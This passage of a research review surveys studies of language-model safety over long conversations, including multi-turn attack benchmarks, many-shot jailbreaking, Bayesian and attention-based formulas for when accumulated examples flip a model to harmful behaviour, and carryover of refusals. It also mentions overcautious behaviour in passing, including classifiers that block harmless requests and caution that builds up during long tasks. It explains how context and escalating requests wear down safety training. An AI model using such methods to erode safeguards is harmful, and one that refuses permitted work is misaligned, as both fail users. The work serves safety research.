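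A longer conversation has more replies that could fail, so these figures don't necessarily show that replies become less safe as a conversation goes on. If each of seven replies carried the same risk as the only reply in a one-turn conversation, up to seven times as many conversations could be unsafe, and no model clearly exceeded that limit. Short conversations also differ from the early turns of long ones. About 5% of the seven-turn conversations were unsafe at the first turn, half the rate of the one-turn conversations, presumably because a simulated user with a single message has to press harder at once.

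*BLINDSPOT*, by Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), tests longer interactions, using 13 models as agents with files, messages and other tools. Its conversations average 14.7 turns, and an adversarial user adapts to what the agent does. The rate at which agents did something the rules prohibited ranged from 2% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 58% for Mistral Large 3. Llama-3.3-70B, at 7%, did slightly better than the newer GPT-5.6 Terra, at 8%. These rates cover whole conversations, so they show that models differ widely after long interactions but not whether the gap has grown since the first turn.

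### Requests that become worse

In all these studies, a falling score could reflect a change in the user's requests. This is especially clear in *JMedEthicBench* by Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), a set of Japanese conversations about medical ethics. The simulated attacker typically opens with an innocent academic question, then adds a fictional or historical frame, and ends with an openly harmful request. Liu and colleagues tested 22 models on 2,345 such three-turn conversations, and two other models scored every reply from 1 (most harmful) to 10 (safest).

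The median score fell from about 9.5 on the first turn to 6.5 on the second and 5.5 on the third. But the first turn often contains nothing to refuse, so a high score there doesn't show that the model would answer a risky opening request safely. Part of the fall must come from the later questions being harder.

However, the models reacted very differently to the same questions, and most of that difference did not show in the innocent openings. Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 stayed above 9 throughout, and GPT-5 stayed between 8 and 9. Several models specialised in medicine dropped below 4 by the third turn.

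Liu and colleagues also had a rare chance to see the effect of training, because they could compare two of the medical models with the general models they were built from. Averaged over the conversation, Qwen3-8B scored 5.60 and its medical version 4.50, while the larger Qwen3-32B scored 6.40 and its medical version 4.85. The test questions were the same for both versions, so the lower scores show that the further training changed the models' disposition and that the change persisted beyond the opening.

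In *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied four-turn conversations in which the danger often becomes visible only when the model connects several messages. In one, a teenager worries about their place on a livestreamer's list of top fans, then mentions borrowing from a classmate and secretly using family money. Their last message, that they want to send more gifts tonight, sounds fairly harmless on its own.

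Wang and colleagues gave 13 open-weight models 100 such conversations and 715 single messages, and scored the responses to both from −2 to +2. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.73. InternLM2.5-20B came first on single messages and third on conversations. GLM-4-32B rose from sixth to first, and DeepSeek-V2-Lite fell from third to eighth. The two sets contain different situations, so these changes in rank can't be attributed to conversation length alone. They may show that recognising a risk spread over four messages is partly a separate skill from responding well to an obvious one.

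### A claim that conversations converge

In all these tests, the user either wants something harmful or is heading into danger. *Useless but Safe?* (Zheng, Morgan and colleagues, 2026) instead studies users with harmless aims whose first message sounds suspicious. A user might ask how to impersonate a celebrity on social media and then explain that they are taking a marketing course. Its test, CarryOnBench, has 5,970 conversations built from 398 opening requests. The conversations are 4 to 12 turns long, but the paper counts each message as a turn, so each conversation contains two to six replies from the model.

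In two-thirds of the conversations, the user clarified their purpose at least once. In the rest, they only pushed back, rephrased the request or said things like "I see". A judge model scored each reply from 1 to 5 against rules on prohibited use, and replies scoring 4 or more counted as harmful.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that conversations end up at similar levels of harmfulness however conservatively the model starts. They sorted the conversations by whether the first reply gave none, some or most of the useful information the model could provide when it knew the user's purpose. After clarifications, all three groups had average harm scores between 3.0 and 3.3.

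The result suggests that a flat refusal at the start does not protect the rest of the conversation. But each group of conversations contains replies from many models, so the result doesn't show that cautious and less cautious models become alike. The scores for individual models show that they did not. After clarifications, the average harm score was 2.1 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 3.9 for four other models. Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen3-Next-80B gave harmful first replies at almost the same rate, 9.3% and 9.4%, but in conversations with clarifications, 20% of Claude Sonnet 4's contained a harmful reply, compared with 65% of Qwen's.

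Zheng and colleagues also found that safer first replies predicted safer conversations, even after accounting for length and the number of clarifications. That seems to contradict their claim of convergence, though some of the connection is built into the scoring. They score a conversation by its worst reply, which may be the first.

For all 14 models, the share of conversations with a harmful reply was higher than the share of first replies that were harmful. As with the companions, extra chances to fail could explain part of this. The conversations contain four replies on average, so if later replies were no riskier than first ones, the share could be at most four times the first-turn rate. Six models exceeded that limit. For Qwen3-Next-80B the limit would be 38%, but 65% of its conversations had a harmful reply, so its later replies must have been harmful more often than its first ones.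 Claude Haiku 4.5 went from 7.9% to 12.2%, which is compatible with no change in the risk of each reply.

Some of what the judge called harmful may have been information these users legitimately needed. The models' willingness to say more after an explanation is therefore partly a success, and Zheng and colleagues consider it one when the added information is safe.

### Order and spread across the studies

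The next table compares first-turn and later scores in the four studies with an available rank correlation. The ranges are percentages, from the best model to the worst.

| Study | Scores compared | Models | First range | Later range | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jamil and Schmitt | Unsafe replies at turn 1 and turn 3 | 8 | 14.8–55.0 | 12.0–86.4 | 0.88 |
| Liao and colleagues | Unsafe conversations of one turn and of seven | 10 | 1.2–23.2 | 5.4–57.9 | 0.88 |
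| Zheng and colleagues | Harmful first reply and any harmful reply | 14 | 4.3–39.4 | 12.2–67.2 | 0.64 |
| Wang and colleagues | Mean score on single messages and on four-turn conversations | 13 | – | – | 0.73 |

All four correlations are clearly positive, so a model that does well on opening requests will usually do better than average in a short conversation. But they are low enough for individual models to move several places in the ranking. With so few models, the differences between the correlations mean little.

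In the second and third rows, the range can widen even if nothing about the models' replies changes, because the later score counts whole conversations, which give each model several chances to fail. Suppose two models had the best and worst one-turn failure rates found by Liao and colleagues, 1.2% and 23.2%, and each kept its rate, independently, at every one of seven turns. Then 8% and 84% of their conversations would contain a failure. Only the first row compares single replies at two points in the same conversations, so it is the best evidence here that models' behaviour diverges over the first few turns.

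None of these four studies goes beyond seven turns, so a gap that widens in them could still close later. Only Salmani and Lewis measured later turns, and the gaps they found at the fifty-first reply were much smaller than the 74 points in *TAF-MED*. Gaps might narrow late in a conversation, but the difference could just as well come from testing three models instead of eight, or from letting each model play its own user.

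### Does the number of turns matter by itself?

CarryOnBench nearly separates the effect of length from that of content, because its conversations with and without clarifications have the same range of lengths. Harm scores rose in both, but for all 14 models they rose less when the user explained nothing. The increase over the first reply was 0.2 points without clarifications and 0.6 with them for Claude Haiku 4.5, and 0.7 and 1.3 for GPT-5.4. What the user said therefore mattered in addition to the conversation's length. Asking again with a legitimate purpose attached raised a reply's harm score more than twice as much as explaining the purpose alone.

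*Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) reports how often eight models refused harmful tasks when judged on a single reply and when working as agents over many steps. The two refusal rates differed by only six percentage points on average. Four models refused more often in the longer runs and four less often. The comparison is rough because the two tests also differed in their instructions and in the tools they offered. The longer runs also differ from the conversations that went badly, because their extra turns came from the model's work on the task and not from a user who kept asking.

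## How accumulated examples outweigh a model's starting tendency

If the number of turns does little by itself, the effect of a long conversation must come mostly from what the turns contain. Researchers have studied repeated examples of the same behaviour in particular detail. After enough examples, a model can become likely to do something it was very unlikely to do at first.

### Learning without a change in the weights

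If a context lists English words, each followed by its French translation, and ends with "bread", a language model will probably continue with "pain", even if nobody told it to translate. This is called in-context learning: the model learns a task from examples in its context while its weights stay the same. This helps the model predict text, because a page that begins as a word list usually continues as one.

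The same ability can work against safety training. In the many-shot effect, many examples of a behaviour in the context make a model more likely to show it, even if its developers trained it not to. Anil, Durmus and colleagues found this in the most widely used models of the time, with up to hundreds of examples (*Many-shot Jailbreaking*, 2024). The effect followed a power law, so each doubling of the number of examples weakened the model's resistance by roughly the same proportion. Anthropic's summary of the research, *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), reports the same kind of power law for harmless tasks. The effect is therefore probably ordinary in-context learning applied to unwelcome examples.

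Anthropic also tried training a model to refuse such inputs. The model then needed more examples before it gave harmful replies, but still gave them eventually. According to Schaeffer, who co-wrote the paper, the scaling law stayed the same. The training changed the model's starting tendency more than the rate at which added examples shifted it. Screening and altering the input before it reached the model worked better.

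### Prior odds and evidence

A power law describes the curve but doesn't explain why training should shift it. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) propose an explanation based on Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence. They treat a model's reply as depending on which of two concepts applies, such as answering as a narcissist would or answering in the usual way, and they treat the context as evidence about which one applies.

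The rule is easiest to follow in odds. Suppose the odds of the unwanted concept are 1 to 1,000 before any examples, and the examples are 500 times as probable under that concept as under the usual one. Multiplying the two gives new odds of 500 to 1,000, or 1 to 2. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the log of the new odds is the log of the prior odds plus the log of 500, which is the evidence from the examples.

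If every example points the same way, an ideal reasoner's evidence grows in proportion to the number of examples, *N*. Earlier studies found that language models get less out of each further example. Bigelow and colleagues therefore assume that the *n*th example contributes in proportion to *n*^(−α), with α between 0 and 1. These contributions add up to a total that grows approximately as *N*^(1−α), so the equation becomes

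log *o*(*N*) = *b* + γ*N*^(1−α)

Here *o*(*N*) is the odds of the unwanted behaviour after *N* examples, *b* is the natural logarithm of the prior odds, and γ is the strength of the evidence. The probability of the behaviour is *o*/(1 + *o*). It hardly moves at first, then rises quickly and levels off near 100%. It passes 50% when the evidence has cancelled the prior, which happens at

*N*\* = (−*b*/γ)^(1/(1−α))

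### A test with persona questions

Bigelow and colleagues tested the equation with five sets of 1,000 questions, each asking whether a given statement was something the model would say. The sets covered psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. The context contained up to 128 earlier questions, all with answers that fit the persona. The researchers then measured the probability that the model's answer to the next question would also fit. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, three open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion weights.

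They also changed the starting odds directly by steering, which means adding a fixed pattern of numbers to a model's internal activity. In the full equation, steering adds a term *am*, where *m* is the strength of the push and *a* its effect per unit. Pushing toward the persona reduced the number of examples needed, and pushing away from it increased that number. This resembles a comparison between a more and a less cautious version of one model, and the two influences did add up roughly as the equation requires. (Very strong steering broke the pattern and sent the answers toward chance.)

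The researchers fitted the equation at some steering strengths and predicted the results at others. The correlation between predicted and measured probabilities, averaged across the five personas, was 0.98 for Llama and Qwen and 0.97 for Gemma. For the flip points, the correlations ranged from 0.91 to 0.97.

These predictions capture well how examples and starting odds combine, but they don't show that enough examples will change every behaviour. Bigelow and colleagues chose personas that they expected the models to adopt almost completely within 128 examples. They held out some steering strengths when fitting their model, but not the longer contexts, so the test gives little evidence about predicting a long conversation from a short one. Answering "yes" to a narcissistic statement is also very different from helping someone do harm. Size gave no protection, since a Llama model with 70 billion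 weights adopted the personas after only a few examples.

A good fit also doesn't establish that a model carries out anything like Bayes' rule. In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) fitted a related Bayesian formula to seven models with 1 to 405 billion weights. Its average error was about the same as that of three non-Bayesian formulas. But when they fitted the formulas to only the first 5% of each curve from small networks trained on artificial data, the Bayesian one predicted the remaining 95% best.

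### How much a stronger prior delays the flip

Suppose α is 0.5 and γ is 1, so that the evidence equals the square root of the number of examples. The first example multiplies the odds of the unwanted behaviour by 2.7, but the hundredth by only 1.05. The table gives the probability of that behaviour in two invented models, with prior odds of 1 to 1,000 and 1 to 100,000.

| Examples | Prior odds 1 to 1,000 | Prior odds 1 to 100,000 |
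|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| 16 | 5% | 0.05% |
| 48 | 50% | 1% |
| 85 | 91% | 9% |
| 133 | 99% | 50% |
| 256 | 99.99% | 99% |

The second model's prior is a hundred times as strong as the first's, but the second model needs only 2.8 times as many examples to flip. This is because the number of examples needed is proportional to the square of the logarithm of the prior's strength. The natural logarithm of 1,000 is 6.9, and its square is about 48. For 100,000, the logarithm is 11.5 and the square is about 133.

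In a test with a hundred opening requests, both models would usually score 100%, so the test would not reveal the difference between them. Yet after 85 examples, their probabilities differ by 82 percentage points. After 256, they are almost equal again because both are near their ceiling. In this example, the more cautious model gets there too, but needs more examples. The odds differ by a factor of a hundred throughout.

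A developer could delay the flip more by reducing the weight of examples than by strengthening the prior. Halving γ in the weaker model moves its flip point from 48 examples to 191, compared with 133 for the hundredfold stronger prior. The effect of safety training therefore depends heavily on whether it changes the prior or γ.

Arora and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after the training that turned it into an assistant. The training had lowered the estimated prior of unsafe behaviours, but enough examples still brought them back. This agrees with Anthropic's result, although Arora and colleagues suggest that there may have been too little of this training compared with the training before it.

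Experiments on small networks also show that training can change more than the prior, which is the model's starting tendency. The researchers first trained the networks on five artificial sources of text, then continued with only one. Modest amounts of this extra training mainly changed the priors, and larger networks needed more of it to shift them. But when the researchers used a method that teaches a network to prefer one continuation over another, what the network had learned about each source changed too. A developer might therefore be able to slow the rate at which examples outweigh the prior, as well as change the prior itself, though these networks are far too simple to show how.

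### Ordinary conversations as evidence

All these experiments fill the context with examples that favour the same concept, which few conversations do. *N* is the number of examples of a behaviour, not the number of turns. If a user talks about work for forty turns, and those turns are equally probable under both concepts, they add no evidence for either, so the prior matters as much at turn forty-one as at the start.

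Refusals in the transcript are evidence for the usual concept. Bigelow and colleagues tested only unanimous examples, but their derivation counts the answers that fit each concept, so it extends easily to a mixture. With *k* unwanted replies and *r* safe ones, the evidence is γ(*k* − *r*)/(*k* + *r*)^α. With the table's values, fifty unwanted replies raise odds of 1:1,000 to slightly better than even. Thirty unwanted replies and twenty safe ones raise them only to about 1:240, and an even split leaves them unchanged.

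Salmani and Lewis's long adversarial conversations allow a rough check. Averaged over their six pairings of model and goal, the odds of an unsafe reply rose about 24-fold between the first reply and the sixth, then only about doubled by the fifty-first. If every turn had added another example of an unsafe reply, with α at 0.5, that early growth would have led to more than 99% unsafe replies by the end, but the actual figure was about 70%. The many safe replies in those transcripts may have held the rate down, or α may be much closer to 1 in conversations than in lists of examples.

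The models in *TAF-MED* probably differed in more than their prior odds. If they had differed only in prior odds and had received equally strong evidence, the equation implies that the ratio between the worst and best models' odds of an unsafe reply would have stayed about the same, but it rose from 7 to 47 over the three turns. The models may have given different weight to the same messages, or their own replies may have supplied different evidence.

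### A proof that long enough prompts exist

In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) write a model's distribution over text as a mixture of a badly behaved component with a small weight *w* and a well-behaved one with weight 1 − *w*. Text that is more probable under the bad component than under the good one raises the bad component's share of the next reply, just as examples raise the odds in the Bayesian account. The result they proved can be misread as saying that every long conversation must end badly.

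Their main theorem states that some prompt will make the model behave almost as badly as the bad component, however small *w* is. A prompt of this many sentences is enough:

(1/β)(log(1/*w*) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

Here ε is how close the model's behaviour must come to that of the bad component, on a scale from −1 to +1, and β is a lower limit on the average evidence from each sentence the bad component generates. Making *w* a hundred times smaller adds 4.6/β sentences to the prompt. Wolf and colleagues estimate β at between 5 and 20 for models in the Llama family, so this much extra caution would add less than one sentence. The increase is so small partly because their evidence doesn't weaken with each further sentence, whereas it does when α is above 0.

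The theorem needs strong assumptions. The weight *w* must be above zero, which is easy to accept. But the bad component must also behave badly after every possible prompt, and its text must remain distinguishable from the good component's however long it gets. Any distribution can be split in two, but not necessarily into components with these properties. Wolf and colleagues couldn't extract such a bad component from a real model, so their experiments substituted a model trained to behave badly. Llama 2 13B Chat did come to resemble this substitute after about three sentences.

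A further theorem covers conversations. A model that starts out well behaved will probably answer well at first, and its answers then strengthen the good component. To be sure of overcoming this effect, the user has to supply extra text at least as long as everything the model has written. If a user writes two sentences a turn and gets ten back, then after fifty turns the user has written 100 sentences and the model 500, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the user will overcome the model's good behaviour. That could still happen, because less text may be enough in practice. The theorem is also about adversaries who choose their words to favour the bad component, which someone talking about their job usually doesn't do.

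### The George Washington University tipping formula

Johnson and Huo (2026), two physicists at George Washington University, instead look for the turning point inside the network. In *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI*, they derive a formula for how many good outputs a model will produce before a bad one. *Patterns* published the paper on 8 October 2026, according to Live Science's *Physicists develop early warning system*.

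A language model represents pieces of text as vectors, which are lists of numbers. In the attention step, it weighs the vectors of earlier pieces and blends them. The weights depend on dot products, which are larger when two vectors are long and point in similar directions. Johnson and Huo represent good output with a vector **B** and bad output with a vector **D**. In their simplified account, the model next produces the output whose vector has the larger dot product with the blend.

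If the opening text favours **D**, the output is bad immediately. If it favours **B**, a good output joins the context and changes the blend. What happens next depends on whether **B**·**D** is larger than **B**·**B**. If it is smaller, good output can continue indefinitely. If it is larger, each good output moves the blend toward the point where **D** wins. This sounds odd, but it can happen when **D** is a longer vector than **B** and points in nearly the same direction. The number of good outputs before the switch is then

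*n*\* = Σ(**P**ᵢ·**B** − **P**ᵢ·**D**)e^(**P**ᵢ·**B**/*T*) / [(**B**·**D** − **B**·**B**)e^(**B**·**B**/*T*)]

rounded up to a whole number, or zero if the result is negative. The **P**ᵢ are the pieces of the conversation so far, and *T* is a scaling constant. The numerator measures how strongly the conversation favours good output, and the denominator how much of that advantage each new good output uses up.

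In one of the paper's illustrations, **B** is (0.8, 0), **D** is (0.9, 0.5), and the conversation contains two pieces of neutral text at (0.4, −0.3) and two pieces of added text. With *T* set to 1, the switch comes after one good output if the added text is at (0.2, 0.2), which leans toward **D**, and after four if it is at (−0.2, −0.2). What a user has said earlier can therefore hasten or delay the switch.

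Johnson and Huo tested the formula on six small models, including GPT-2, with 124 to 410 million weights. It correctly predicted whether the switch would be immediate or delayed in 15 of 16 cases, excluding two borderline ones. But always predicting an immediate switch would have been right in 13 of all 18 cases, so the test included very few delayed switches, the kind that matters for long conversations. In the published version, which covers seven models from three companies, the formula predicted 18 of 19 switches correctly, according to the Russian newspaper Российская газета's report *Созданная учеными формула ловит момент, когда ИИ начинает давать сомнительные ответы* (2026).

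In the formula, *n*\* counts pieces of output rather than turns, and one reply can contain many pieces. The six models tested are raw text predictors without a chat assistant's safety training, so the tests can't show how trained caution affects the switch. Johnson and Huo accept that such training could separate **B** and **D** enough to make good output permanently stable for some requests. They argue that a new subject or a hostile prompt could restore the conditions for a switch, but they didn't test this on a trained assistant. A follow-up, *Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs* (2026), derives the condition for a simplified attention-only network and finds that adding layers can delay the switch.

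In Bigelow and colleagues' Bayesian account, a run of good replies is evidence that more should follow, but under Johnson and Huo's tipping formula, it can use up the model's margin of safety. Experimenters could test this by placing different numbers of good replies before the same request.

### What developers report about current models

Developers' documents from 2026 give some reason to think that current products resist manipulation better, but they don't include a curve like the one Anil and colleagues measured. Anthropic reports finding no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Claude Fable 5.1. It also runs separate classifiers that block some requests, and they are set cautiously enough to block some harmless ones. These classifiers may help a product withstand many examples even if the underlying model would eventually follow them, so the result doesn't provide an estimate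 of the model's prior or the strength of the evidence.

Accumulated context may sometimes make a model more cautious. Anthropic's developer guide *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* lists "caution that builds up" among the topics specific to its newest models. If this means that models grow more hesitant during a long task, developers are now dealing with that problem as well as the more familiar loss of caution.

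## How a model's earlier replies shape its later ones

In an ordinary conversation, the model's earlier replies are the examples of how the assistant behaves. Carryover is the tendency for behaviour in one reply to recur in the next. It can preserve refusals as well as concessions.

Suppose the user with the sleeping pills asks how far they can exceed the prescribed dose, and the model gives a number. That reply becomes part of the transcript. If the user then asks about taking the pills with wine, the model is continuing a text in which the assistant answers such questions, so it is more likely to answer directly than it would be in a new conversation. A second direct answer would add another example to the transcript. If the model had declined the first question and suggested a pharmacist, it would have been more likely to refuse the second for the same reason.

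### Consistency within a single reply

This tendency is easiest to see inside one reply. Language models are autoregressive: they generate each token based on all the earlier ones, including those they have just written. In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) call a model autoregressively consistent on a set of texts if, for any small margin ε, each text has a point after which the model gives the actual next token a probability above 1 − ε.

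Lyu and colleagues checked how close two Llama models came to this before any safety training, using 256 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. For both kinds of reply, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few tokens and then stayed higher. It remained far below 1, but they argue that even 0.5 is high for ordinary language, where many different words would fit.

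Training changes a model little where its predictions are already nearly certain. If a model assigns the rest of a refusal a probability above 1 − ε once the refusal has begun, the adjustments from those later tokens shrink roughly in proportion to √ε. Safety training then mostly teaches the model to begin a refusal, because the model already tends to continue one it has begun.

The model begins a new reply after each user message, and this training has the most effect at the beginning of a reply. Earlier replies could therefore influence the next one less than the start of a reply influences the rest of it.

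### Planted mistakes

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model's mistakes lead to more mistakes, using simple arithmetic. The context contained a list of words, each with a number. At each turn the user named a word, and the model had to add that word's number to a running total. The researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with a history in which they controlled the share of mistakes.

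The more mistakes the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. This was true even of models with more than 200 billion parameters, which were almost perfect when the history was correct. The scoring checked only the latest addition, so a wrong total at turn 99 did not automatically make turn 100 wrong.

Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering showed no such effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the models' training may have rewarded success at the task over continuing a pattern. The context also no longer included the models' earlier reasoning, so they may have worked out each turn independently. But reasoning doesn't remove carryover in general. *Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on eight reasoning tasks and found that failed attempts in the context lowered performance by 10 to 20%.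 The new errors were structurally similar to the earlier ones.

*What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) altered models' replies in conversations that had gone badly and found that changes at some positions in the history affected the outcome much more than changes at others. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) reports that in real conversations, models often answered about as well without seeing their own earlier replies, and that removing those replies partly restored performance on maths problems.

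### Measuring carryover in refusals

These experiments concern correct answers, but Simhi and colleagues also measured refusals, hallucination (giving false answers) and sycophancy (telling users what they seem to want to hear). They tested three open models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B) on two sets of questions for each behaviour. For each model and question set, they generated 100 conversations of 20 turns, normally choosing each question to resemble the one before. Every conversation opened with a planted example, which was a refusal in the refusal conversations.

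They then fitted the two-state model, with refusal and non-refusal as the states. On SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe requests, a refusal followed a refusal with probability 0.90, and a non-refusal followed a non-refusal with probability 0.67. The sum of these two probabilities, called the trace, is 1.57. If the previous reply made no difference, the two probabilities would be the chance of refusing and the chance of not refusing, so the trace would be 1. If the model always stayed in the same state, the trace would be 2.

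In the earlier notation, *a* is 0.10 and *b* is 0.33, so each turn multiplies a difference by 1 − *a* − *b* = 0.57, which is the trace minus 1. If only the latest reply matters, about 6% of an initial difference remains after five turns and less than half a per cent after ten. The trace varied between models, and Simhi and colleagues give its spread as 0.13. A trace lower by that amount, 1.44, would leave 2% after five turns, and one higher by that amount, 1.70, would leave 17%.

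Exactly the same figures would also result if a model copied its previous choice 57% of the time and otherwise chose without regard to it, refusing in 77% of those cases. The 6% would then be the chance that the model copied its previous choice on all five turns.

The next table gives the average trace for the three models, first with similar questions in a row and then with the questions shuffled.

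| Behaviour | Dataset | Similar questions | Shuffled questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | SORRY-Bench | 1.57 | 1.09 |
| Refusal | Do-Not-Answer | 1.59 | 1.04 |
| Sycophancy | User suggests a right answer | 1.33 | 1.12 |
| Sycophancy | User suggests a wrong answer | 1.14 | 1.06 |
| Hallucination | Natural Questions | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Hallucination | TriviaQA | 1.12 | 1.01 |

With similar questions, refusals carried over most strongly. For GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, Simhi and colleagues report traces between 0.99 and 1.40 on the sycophancy and hallucination questions, broadly similar to those of the open models. They left out refusals for these two models because the companies' filters would have interfered, so the results don't show how strongly refusals carry over in them.

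### Similar questions and similar replies

Carryover in refusals nearly disappeared when the topic changed at every turn. Simhi and colleagues conclude that carryover depends on a coherent conversation. That may be partly right, since a refusal to discuss explosives is a poor guide to how the assistant will handle a question about tax. But even a model that ignores the earlier conversation tends to give similar replies to similar questions, which could also help explain the result.

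A hypothetical model with no memory refuses every request on half of all topics and half of the requests on the others. If each conversation stays on one topic, 83% of refusals are followed by another refusal, and 50% of non-refusals are followed by another non-refusal. The trace of the transition matrix, which is the sum of these two probabilities, is 1.33, even though no reply has influenced any other. If the questions are shuffled across conversations, the trace falls to 1.

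A further test by Simhi and colleagues helps with this problem. They compared Llama's replies to the same question after a refusal and after a reply that wasn't one. Llama was about 17 percentage points more likely to refuse after a refusal on SORRY-Bench, and about 5 points more likely on Do-Not-Answer. The SORRY-Bench result corresponds to a trace of 1.17, which leaves only 3% of an initial difference after two turns. The test covered one model and a selected set of questions, so it can't replace the main estimate, but it suggests that a large part of the 0.57 came from the questions.

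Llama's replies to repeated questions support this. The researchers always took the model's most probable next token, so any difference between two replies to the same question had to come from the earlier conversation. Yet only about 10% of repeated SORRY-Bench requests got a refusal in one conversation and an answer in another.

Replies two and three turns back appeared to influence the next reply far less than the latest one did. The conversation's topic could also explain this smaller effect, because three refusals in a row are better evidence of a sensitive topic than one.

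The labels are also rough. A reply counted as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "I'm sorry", "cannot" or even "don't". In a manual check of 900 replies across the three behaviours, about 6.5% of the labels were wrong.

### The angle between refusing and answering

Simhi and colleagues also examined the open models' internal representations. Each layer of a model represents the text it processes as a long list of numbers, which can be treated as an arrow in a space with thousands of dimensions. The researchers recorded this arrow at the first token of each reply, averaged it separately over refusals and non-refusals, and measured the angle between the two averages.

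The angle ranged from 43 to 67 degrees across models on SORRY-Bench, but was never more than 14 degrees on the hallucination questions. Across the 18 pairings of model and dataset, the rank correlation between angle and trace was 0.78, so behaviours that a model represents more distinctly also tended to persist more. Simhi and colleagues describe this as a "geometric trap", in which a large gap between two internal states makes it hard for the model to move from one to the other.

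Two results from Simhi and colleagues count against a literal trap. When the conversation switched between refusing and answering on SORRY-Bench, the model's internal state turned through 94% of the full angle on average. On the hallucination questions, it turned through only 48 to 71%, even though carryover was weakest there. When the researchers shuffled the questions, the angles hardly changed, while the trace for refusals fell almost to 1. The angle probably measures how clearly a model distinguishes refusing from answering, whatever happened earlier in the conversation. The researchers note that their correlation does not establish a cause.

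### When a refusal makes an answer more likely

Earlier replies can also have the opposite effect on later ones. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) borrowed a technique from social psychology in which someone makes a large request, gets a refusal and then asks for less. Jordan first asked nine models for a complete ranking of some class of institutions, such as which are the worst offenders, presented as objectively correct. After the models refused, Jordan asked for a single pick, worded as an opinion.

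Claude Opus 5 answered the smaller request 29% of the time in a new conversation and 66% of the time after refusing the larger one. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate fell from 25% to 2%. To separate the effect of refusing from the effect of the request getting smaller, Jordan also had the models refuse something unrelated first. The unrelated refusal made Opus 5 and Opus 4.5 more likely to answer, by 17 and 11 percentage points, and five other models less likely, by at least 12 points.

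Answering a harmless question first made all nine models less willing to give the opinion than they were in a new conversation or after refusing the larger request. Opus 5 gave its opinion in only 11% of conversations that began with a harmless question. On SORRY-Bench, by contrast, models were more likely to refuse after a refusal than after an answer.

Jordan found no such benefit for requests that ask for something usable, such as instructions, code or a message to send. Opus 5's willingness to answer these requests fell by 13 points after a refusal of a larger version, and no model's willingness rose by more than chance could explain. Jordan suggests that models keep following the policy stated in their earlier refusals. A model that has declined to declare an objective ranking can still offer an opinion, but if it has declined to help someone exceed their dose, the same policy rules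 out helping them exceed it by a smaller amount. If so, refusals should carry over best in the cases where safety depends on them.

Observational data can make an opening refusal look much more protective than it is. Jordan cites tests in several languages in which attacks succeeded in 6.6% of conversations that opened with a refusal and in 54.7% of those that did not. Some of that gap must come from differences between the requests.

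### Records of harmful actions

Models also differ in how they respond to a record of bad behaviour. In *History Anchors*, Rodríguez Salgado (2026) gave 17 models a short account of three harmful actions already taken and asked them to choose the next action from two safe and two harmful options. Under neutral instructions, the strongest models from Anthropic and OpenAI never chose a harmful option, while some models from Google and DeepSeek often did.

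When pressured to stay consistent with the record, most of the models that had been safe chose a harmful option in nearly every scenario. The same pressure had little effect when the recorded actions were harmless. Smaller models from Anthropic and OpenAI mostly continued to choose safely.

Every model received the same record, so the differences must come from the models' dispositions. But each test was a single decision, with extended reasoning switched off where possible, and Rodríguez Salgado wrote both the scenarios and the harm ratings. The experiment is good evidence that a harmful history can have a large effect under some instructions, though it doesn't show how long the effect lasts.

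### A stance that lasted

In *Pole-Anchored Measurement of Relational Positioning*, Chen (2026) found a lasting effect. Chen measured whether a model encourages a user to turn to other people or presents itself as the user's only support. Instructions at the start pushed some conversations toward the first stance and others toward the second. Chen then replaced these instructions with ordinary ones and continued both kinds of conversation with the same neutral messages.

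The two kinds stayed about 60 points apart on a 100-point scale in contexts of up to 36 turns. The gap stopped growing after about six turns of building up the stance, and changing the order of those turns made little difference. Deleting the turns that had caused a shift reversed it, but leaving them in place and waiting did not. In short contexts, however, the effect of a single assertion shrank by about 80% each turn.

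The Bayesian account explains most of this. Neutral messages add no evidence for either stance, while several turns in one tone add a good deal, and deleting those turns removes it. The account less easily explains why a single assertion's effect fades quickly, because the assertion is still in the context.

Chen describes a model's stance as something that accumulates and does not spring back. The effect Chen calls "lock-in" doesn't require two stable states, just as two marbles pushed to different places on a flat table stay apart without a hollow to hold either one. Chen had earlier suggested two stable states but withdrew the suggestion because the necessary test had not been run. If no stable state holds the stance in place, enough turns in the other direction should move the model back.

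The main results come from three small open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Human judges agreed well on extreme replies but hardly at all on moderate ones, so Chen relies only on large contrasts. In another comparison, the stance kept 46% of its initial shift after the instructions were removed and neutral turns followed, while facts about the user kept 78% of their influence.

Chen's result also concerns the assistant's relationship with the user, not its willingness to give dangerous help. On a separate safety test, a conflict involving another person lowered DeepSeek's pass rate from 91% to 86% and Qwen's from 100% to 99%, differences that could be due to chance. (Yang (2026), in *When History Overrides Intent*, uses "lock-in" differently, for assistants that put their picture of a user, formed in earlier exchanges, above the user's latest instruction.)

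### Sudden switches behind a gradual decline

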